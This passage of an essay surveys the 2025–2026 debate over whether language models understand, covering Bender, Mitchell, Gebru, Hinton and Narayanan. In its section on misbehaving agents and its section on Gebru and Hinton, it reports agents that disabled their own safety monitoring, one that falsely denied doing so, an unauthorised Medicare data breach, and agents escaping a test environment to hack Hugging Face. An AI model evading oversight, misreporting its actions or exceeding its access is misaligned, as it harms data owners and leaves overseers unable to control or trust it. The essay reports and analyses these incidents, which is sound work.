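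If understanding is defined as competent behaviour, these systems understand a good deal of mathematics, though they still fail often. OpenAI's model made progress on fewer than one in ten of the problems it received. It also did badly at explanation, which *Understanding Understanding* counts towards competence. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

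The systems seem likely to have an internal model of primes or networks, since something has to tell a promising step from a useless one. But a correct proof can't show whether that something is a set of concepts or the enormous store of correlations that Mitchell and Krakauer describe. To find out, researchers would need to intervene in the model, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT, but OpenAI had not released the model behind its October results.

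The proofs provide little evidence about grounding, which matters least in mathematics because its objects, such as prime numbers, cannot be seen or touched. Success in mathematics fits both Merrill and colleagues' positive result about languages like arithmetic and Piantadosi and Hill's account of meaning, but it does not show that a system knows what sour milk is. It also does not strictly refute Bender and Koller, whose thesis covers only systems that learn from form, because developers now commonly train models on problems whose answers a program can check, and those checks supply something beyond text.

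Experience is equally open. A philosophical zombie could prove the Riemann hypothesis, and so could a conscious being, and their proofs would be identical.

The results do weaken one argument from the years after the Google dismissals, that claims of great capability were hype because the systems lacked understanding. Anyone who still says these systems understand nothing now has to accept that a system can settle the most famous problem in mathematics without understanding anything. If so, a lack of understanding gives no reassurance about what such systems might do elsewhere. It is much less certain whether the same methods will work as well where nobody can check the answer.

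### Agents that misbehave

The best evidence about harm in 2026 came from agents, language models that carry out tasks by using computers. In September OpenAI disclosed six incidents under a new reporting framework. In one, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October OpenAI disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. It classed two of them as critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The October disclosures brought the number of published cases to 19.

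In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

A few days after the October disclosures, OpenAI described agents that had weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. The agents had treated routine instructions as permission to do so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent then denied having weakened the monitoring. OpenAI thought the agents might have been harmlessly over-persistent, but it had no explanation it found satisfactory.

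The case resembles the cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that switches off its own camera. In both, a system removes a form of oversight while pursuing an ordinary task, which it could do without hating its supervisors or knowing what supervision is. The agent could also have made the false denial without planning to deceive. Claude 3.5 Haiku had described a method of addition that it did not use, and an agent's account of its own actions may be wrong for the same reason. An engineer who relies on a false account is misled whether or not the agent intended to deceive.

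What happened to the data is the same whichever of the four senses of "understanding" one uses. Safety researchers can accurately point to actions that no one intended, and ethics researchers to a company that deployed unreliable software and told the public months later. The cases are weaker evidence for harm on the scale of extinction, since people found out about the agents and stopped them. It is also hard to tell how common such behaviour is, because OpenAI decides which cases to publish and the 19 incidents could come from thousands of tasks or from billions.

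## What each side now says, 2025 to 2026

On 25 March 2025, Emily Bender and Sébastien Bubeck met at the Computer History Museum in California to debate whether chatbots really understand. Bubeck, who had led the *Sparks* report on GPT-4 at Microsoft, was by then working for OpenAI. The museum's account, *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), suggests that they agreed on several points, and that when they disagreed they were often answering different questions.

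Bender argued that people understand language using context and cues from the speaker, while an LLM learns only from the form of the words. She said a chatbot's reply makes sense because the reader interprets it. In her view, the claim that LLMs understand language is extraordinary and would need extraordinary evidence, including data that companies could not keep hidden. She argued that asking an LLM questions only tests how closely it models its training data.

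Bubeck said that "understanding is in the eye of the beholder". Models had gone from secondary school mathematics to problems that no person could solve alone, but he did not think benchmarks could establish understanding. He thought people had to judge for themselves by probing a system to see how deep it could go. He suggested asking instead whether the chatbot had helped its user understand more.

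A good textbook would pass that last test, since students learn algebra from books, and books don't understand algebra. Bender could therefore accept everything Bubeck said about helpfulness and keep her position. But her account of where meaning comes from doesn't predict which problems the next model will fail to solve, a question closer to what interested Bubeck.

Bender and Bubeck both distrusted benchmarks and disliked the term "artificial intelligence". Neither liked people treating chatbots as human, a subject that came up when the moderator mentioned an article about chatbot therapists that became "stressed" by their patients' traumas. They differed most in their advice. Bender urged people to refuse synthetic text in education, health care and the legal system, where she considered it worse than nothing. Bubeck told people to try the tools and decide for themselves.

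One claim from each side looked weaker in 2026. Bubeck expected nobody to accept a mathematical breakthrough by an LLM until people could fully understand it, but volunteers certified the Riemann proof, which was far too long for anyone to read. Bender's view that questions only test how closely a model fits its training data is hard to reconcile with proofs nobody had written before.

### Bender's description

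Bender had gone further in a November 2024 lecture. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* quotes her as saying that when an LLM's output is correct, "that is just by chance". She compared asking an LLM a question to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers.

Taken literally, this is false, because a random process would not get most exam questions right. A weaker reading is that the same process produces a model's true and false statements, and nothing in it aims at truth. That reading is compatible with any exam score, so no one can use it to predict how often the model will be right.

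In *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article she finished in January 2026, Bender (2026) argues that researchers who credit a model with "capabilities" are extrapolating from a finite set of test questions. She considers test scores insufficient support for such claims without a theory of how the system produces the expected answers more often than chance would. Her alternative explanation is that the model reproduces patterns of words and its testers interpret them as reasoning.

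People can establish that something works before they know how it works. Doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before anyone could explain its effects. A theory would still help people predict where a model will fail, and Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude 3.5 Haiku supplies a small part of the explanation Bender wants, for a few easy tasks.

The article also describes "AI" as a marketing term for separate systems, each built for its own purpose. This is a fair description of programs that play chess or predict how proteins fold, but it fits LLMs less well, since the same model can translate a letter, write a program and work on a theorem.

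In a May 2026 post answering common misconceptions about the phrase "stochastic parrot", Bender wrote that the phrase is a description of language models, not an empirical hypothesis. She granted that models trained on both images and text may meet, in a very thin way, the definition of understanding she had used in 2020.

Bender's concession mostly restates her earlier position, because she and Koller had already accepted that a learner could get some meaning from text paired with photographs. It matters more now because many commercial chatbots train on images, so their makers could claim that the chatbots understand a little by her definition.

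Her treatment of "stochastic parrot" is a bigger departure. The octopus paper predicted that a system trained on form alone would eventually fail a sufficiently sensitive test. If "stochastic parrot" only describes how a model works, new abilities can't refute it, but it also gives no reason to expect abilities to stop growing.

Bender now emphasizes intent most. In a June 2026 interview for WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, she responded to the claim that humans are parrots too. She agreed that people reuse others' phrases, but said they do so "because they're meaningful to us" and because they want to communicate something. A model's success at difficult tasks provides less evidence about intent than about the other three senses of "understanding".

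### Margaret Mitchell on giving up control

Margaret Mitchell, who wrote *Stochastic Parrots* with Bender and Gebru, published a post in March 2026 whose title denied that AI is a stochastic parrot. She distinguished language models from the larger systems people build on them. The phrase describes a language model, while a chatbot or an agent may also search the web, run programs or send its work to a proof checker. Calling the model a parrot therefore doesn't settle what the whole system can do.

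She had moved on to those larger systems a year earlier. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), all four at Hugging Face, arranged agents in five levels and argued that people face greater risks as they hand over more control.

| Level | What the language model decides | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
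| Router | Which of two or more paths the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | What functions are available |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next and whether to continue | What functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, in principle |

At the first four levels, the developer has written the code the agent can use and can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code may find a route the developer never thought of. Individually safe steps may also combine into something harmful. Mitchell and colleagues compared this to the safety community's idea of instrumental convergence.

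They wrote that such agents are not known to have mental states, so it is questionable whether they have agency at all. Their example of a potentially catastrophic machine error involved a far simpler computer. In 1980, American warning systems falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles, bomber crews ran to their stations, and people discovered the mistake by comparing different systems.

Mitchell has changed her position on the dangers of AI without giving up her doubts about whether language models understand. In 2023 she objected to the pause letter for ignoring active harms. By 2025 she and her colleagues were warning about loss of control, while still discussing bias, privacy and lost jobs. Their paper comes close to the position, held by few people in 2023, that a system can do enormous damage without understanding anything (see the table of four positions).

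The weakest part of their case is the claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit, because they also say autonomy can make agents more helpful and efficient. Companies evidently saw those benefits too, and by 2026 they were selling agents that write and run code, though developers usually limited where the code could run.

### Critics who grant that the systems work

The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio had defended *Stochastic Parrots* for years, but in 2026 he stopped using the metaphor for agents. In *On Flocks*, a post on his newsletter Cybernetic Forests, he explains that he had tried calling systems in which several language models direct one another "stochastic flocks". He found that when people hear "stochastic parrots", "they often just stop listening".

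Bender replied on social media that the metaphor had become "such a shibboleth" and that this was "not unrelated to misogyny". A shibboleth is a word that shows which group a speaker belongs to. Salvaggio agreed about the misogyny and noted how much of the anger was directed at a metaphor from a paper by women. Bender asked him to consider the privilege that let him walk away from it. They fell out even though they agreed on most of the substance, including that the machines do not think.

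Salvaggio's main argument was a reply to Dan Kagan-Kans, who wrote in late 2025 that the left was missing out on AI because it still regarded LLMs as autocomplete. Salvaggio answered that serious critics' arguments had never depended on the technology being useless. Even when a coding agent works, there are still questions about who is responsible for its faults, who did the hidden labour and how much energy it uses.

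This is true of most of the charges in *Stochastic Parrots*, but "never" is too strong, and Salvaggio was partly choosing which criticisms to keep. Raji and colleagues based *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* on products that did not work, and Bender told her museum audience that synthetic text was worse than nothing.

In October Salvaggio (2026) went through the famous passage sentence by sentence. He still accepts that a language model has no intention to communicate. He writes that access to live timetables makes a railway chatbot more useful, but that the model processes the train's status only as more text. He is least convinced by the claim that a language model's text is not grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind, because companies use people's ratings to fit that text to an imagined reader.

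Ishani Ray and Olivia Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, reject two responses they see among critics of LLMs. Some critics dismiss the models with the parrot metaphor, while others soften their criticism as the models improve. Ray and Guest think both groups are arguing about the wrong thing, and ask "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost". They want to keep the metaphor as a precise account of what people lose when they replace thinking with statistical pattern-matching. They are also concerned about whose work AI displaces, particularly work that women usually do.

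The question of cost would be just as urgent if LLMs understood everything, but Ray and Guest's answer to the question of what people lose assumes that LLMs do not think. They have moved the argument from whether LLMs work to what their use does to people, though part of it still relies on a claim about understanding.

### Gebru and Hinton on the same break-in

In September 2026, much of the public argument about AI concerned OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, where Mitchell and colleagues had written their warning. Gebru and Hinton drew opposite lessons from the incident.

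Gebru told the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻, 2026) that OpenAI's researchers had trained models to exploit security flaws and then tested them without isolating them properly, so the models did what their training had prepared them to do. She found it absurd to call this a super-powerful AI out of control, and said people should ask why the testers had not secured the environment. She warned that companies can use "loss of control" as an excuse, including when a chatbot says something dangerous to a child.

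Hinton told *The Guardian* that agents escaping control and learning to communicate with each other had been science fiction a few years earlier, and that all of it had now happened, according to *Hinton Hits Back at Jensen Huang* (Zimubang [字母榜], 2026).

Both readings can be right. Careless isolation explains why the agents could reach the internet, but not why they attacked a company once they could. Training them to exploit flaws explains some of the attack, and how much depends on exactly what the researchers had told them to do. Safety researchers also recommend Gebru's remedy, proper isolation.

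She has mostly restated her position. She told The Paper that chatbots fundamentally do not understand what they say, and that the features companies have added since GPT-3 do not change the underlying mechanism. As proof she cited a report that an American military AI system had mistaken a merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material. A crew had prepared to board the ship when an officer discovered that the intelligence was wrong and had been generated by an AI.

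The case supports her point that fluent output can be false and that people should check it before they act. It doesn't show that the system understood nothing, since human analysts also misidentify ships. Gebru made the more original claim that stories about a "machine god" persuade officials to trust such systems with life-and-death decisions. If she is right, talk of existential risk could make a catastrophe more likely, though nobody has shown that such stories led the military to buy the software.

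Gebru also said she gives no credence to people who leave AI companies and warn that models are improving themselves or may truly understand. She wants papers, data and code that other researchers can check. The Riemann proof meets much of that standard, because anyone can run the checker. But a rule that excludes insiders, as Gebru once was at Google, would also exclude the people most likely to know about a cover-up.

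Her explanation of the companies' motives is harder to test. She told Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, that OpenAI and Anthropic had talked up existential risk before their planned stock market listings and were now using it as an excuse not to list. Her explanation fits both a listing and a delay, so it doesn't predict much.

In the same interview, she recalled asking Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI and not climate change. He answered that climate change would not kill every single person. If she remembers this correctly, she was arguing with the safety community's most famous donor five years before the octopus paper.

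### Safety advocates turn to measurements

In 2023 Hinton said that his disagreement with LeCun depended on whether ChatGPT understands what it is saying. He still complains about people who don't know what subjective experience is but are sure that AI lacks it, but by 2026 his warnings relied much more on what systems do. In an October interview reported by Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026), he cited systems that get around their limits by finding another way to a goal.

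In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams sets out the broader case made by people who expect superintelligence soon. They think AI will automate most AI research within a few years, which will dramatically speed up progress and transform the world very quickly. Williams is sceptical about the speed and scale, but he takes their evidence seriously, and none of it concerns meaning or intent.

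The best-known measurement comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do. Its researchers work out how long software tasks take skilled people, then find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Since 2019 that length has doubled about every seven months, or roughly tripled each year. Since 2024 it has doubled every three to four months, which is an eightfold to sixteenfold increase each year. Williams also reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, probably mostly because AI is helping to build them.

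Gebru does not trust METR, because donors from the effective altruist network fund it and some of them also invested in Anthropic. Such ties are a good reason to want a second opinion. Other researchers can repeat tests of released models but would find it much harder to check how much of Anthropic's progress is due to AI.

The safety advocates who prominently changed their views in autumn 2026 became more alarmed. Hinton said on the BBC in September that a 10% chance of extinction was not an unreasonable estimate, but that nobody knows how to make a proper one. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and put the risk at over 10% within ten years. Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026) quotes Hinton as saying he once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. It reports that he did not explain the latest change.

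His percentage has changed less than his timeline. According to Zimubang, his estimate was about 10% in 2023, higher a year later, and between 10% and 20% over the next few decades in October 2026. But the same percentage over a shorter period means a higher risk each year. A 10% risk spread evenly over 30 years is about 0.35% a year, while the same risk over ten years is about 1% a year, roughly three times as high.

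Paul Christiano, who had led safety work at the American government's institute, joined Hinton at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. In *'Sock puppets'*, Shivaune Field (2026) reports that both men warned that the time left to make AI safe was shrinking fast. Such reports are a poor guide to opinion across the safety community, because researchers who become slightly less worried seldom make the news.

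Some safety advocates have also taken up current harms. The Future of Life Institute partnered on an October 2026 conference about the psychological effects of chatbots, including on people in crisis. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) quotes Dalia Hashad of the institute as saying, "We are in a public health emergency". The organisers expected more than 75 academics. One of them, the psychologist Mitch Prinstein, had surveyed over 2,000 middle school pupils and found that two to four in each class would rather interact with an AI than with another child.

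This was a new area for an existential risk organisation that critics had accused of ignoring such problems. It was now helping to study the kind of harm that Gebru had complained its warnings were pushing out of public debate. The work may also win it political support, since parents who don't believe in superintelligence may still support rules for chatbots.

Hinton's main demand has also become more practical. He wants companies to prove that an advanced model is safe before they release it, as drug makers must for new medicines. He thinks governments may have only one or two years to prepare. Gebru told The Paper that she wants time to test AI systems thoroughly, and that nobody should use one for military decisions without such testing. They disagree about what the tests should look for, but both would put the burden of proof on the people who build and deploy the systems.

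### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, belong to neither camp. Their book *AI Snake Oil* had criticised overblown claims about AI. In April 2025 they published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they meant that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a new species that might become superintelligent.

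They argue that several steps separate an improved model from its effects on society. Developers have to build products with it, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt, which may take decades. A hospital, for instance, can't safely reorganise its work around a new system the week that system passes a medical exam. Because benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, societies have many chances to influence them.

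Narayanan and Kapoor's position does not require a view on whether LLMs understand. In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they deny that they are sceptical about AI's capabilities. They write that neither disappointment with GPT-5 nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if progress stays fast.

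They make claims that evidence could refute. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also wrote that keeping AI under control without first giving it the right goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard". OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring the following year, which suggests they were too confident, at least about how companies behave.

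Their view of self-improving AI has shifted a little. The 2025 guide said their argument would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, and that researchers were "nowhere close" to that. Narayanan (2026) said in a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the argument holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as self-improvement. He still expected obstacles outside the laboratory to prevent sudden change.

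That September, Anthropic published data on how much of its research AI had automated, and Narayanan responded with views a safety researcher could share. He warned against reading the data as a sign of an intelligence explosion. He pointed out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need engineers and produce software only moderately faster. But he also thought that AI development without people in the process could end human control, and that it was a better target for regulation than computing power.

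By October the essay was prominent enough that The Ezra Klein Show invited Narayanan to defend it, in *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026). Members of both camps reject it. The education writer Audrey Watters criticised the label in a November talk, *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). From the other camp, *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that some of the essay's policies may be right but denies that past technologies are a guide to AI.

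### Can any result count against the parrot?

Critics of the ethics community have long argued that it lost influence by dismissing what AI can do. Soon after GPT-4 appeared, the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge argued that ethics advocates had combined good arguments for transparency and accountability with the claim that the technology was poor, so people who could see it working rejected the good arguments too. A stronger version of this criticism is that no result can count as evidence against calling models "stochastic parrots", so the phrase no longer informs policy.

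The first part is largely true of the phrase as Bender now uses it. Someone could still show that the description is inaccurate, for example by finding something like communicative intent inside a model, but no exam score or proof would show this. Gebru's version is easier to test because she says people can't rely on the models' answers, and researchers can measure how often those answers are wrong.

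Policy often depends on the error rate. A navy needs to know whether a system invents one report in ten or one in 10,000, and whether its officers will notice. Calling the system a "stochastic parrot" gives the same warning in both cases. That warning is useful to an officer who has never thought of checking, but a government can't judge from it when a system has become good enough to use.

The claim about policy is weaker, because most of what Bender asks of governments does not depend on the phrase. In an interview with Gulan (2026), she called for rights to privacy, environmental protection and worker organising, and for ways to verify that media are authentic. Legislators could adopt all of these even if they believed that LLMs understand language. Her call to keep synthetic text out of schools, hospitals and courts is easier to challenge, because it depends partly on how badly the systems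 perform there.

Nobody has measured how much influence the phrase "stochastic parrots" has lost. Gebru said that AI companies and their allies tell legislators to ignore people who use it. Salvaggio saw an audience stop listening. If those impressions are right, opponents can easily use the phrase to dismiss proposals that don't depend on it.

### Does every result confirm the danger?

Critics say safety advocates, too, treat every result as confirmation, taking good performance as a sign that a model is becoming dangerously capable and misbehavior as a sign that people can't control it. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, complains that such warnings take over public debate about once a year. Sinha writes that in September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, they had "completely hijacked popular discourse".

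An incident should make people more worried only if it is more likely when AI is hard to control than when it isn't. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that people will lose control of advanced AI at 10%. If a break-in like the one at Hugging Face is twice as likely if they will lose control as if they won't, the estimate should rise to about 18%. If careless testing would cause such break-ins equally often either way, the estimate should stay at 10%. Someone who raises their estimate after each incident also has to lower it when agents could easily misbehave but don't.

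Hinton's public statements don't meet this standard very well. He says his figure is meant to convey that the risk is serious, and compares it to telling people that a car has a 10% chance of overturning. That is a reasonable way to get people's attention, but it doesn't indicate what would make him lower the figure. Events also couldn't easily prove him wrong, because someone who gives extinction a 10% chance should expect humanity to survive the next ten years.

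The complaint is much less fair to advocates who make predictions about intermediate steps. Those predictions could prove wrong if METR's doubling times lengthen or AI fails to speed up research. Some have already been more accurate than those of less alarmed forecasters. Williams cites a 2022 tournament in which people with excellent forecasting records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025.

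Safety advocates have also admitted mistakes. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, described how AI might develop up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate", but say that most of his predictions about AI's effects on society pointed in the wrong direction, and that he conceded this in a podcast. They have since worked with Kokotajlo and his co-authors on a joint statement of what the two groups agree about, and have joined efforts to choose indicators that could help show which side is right.
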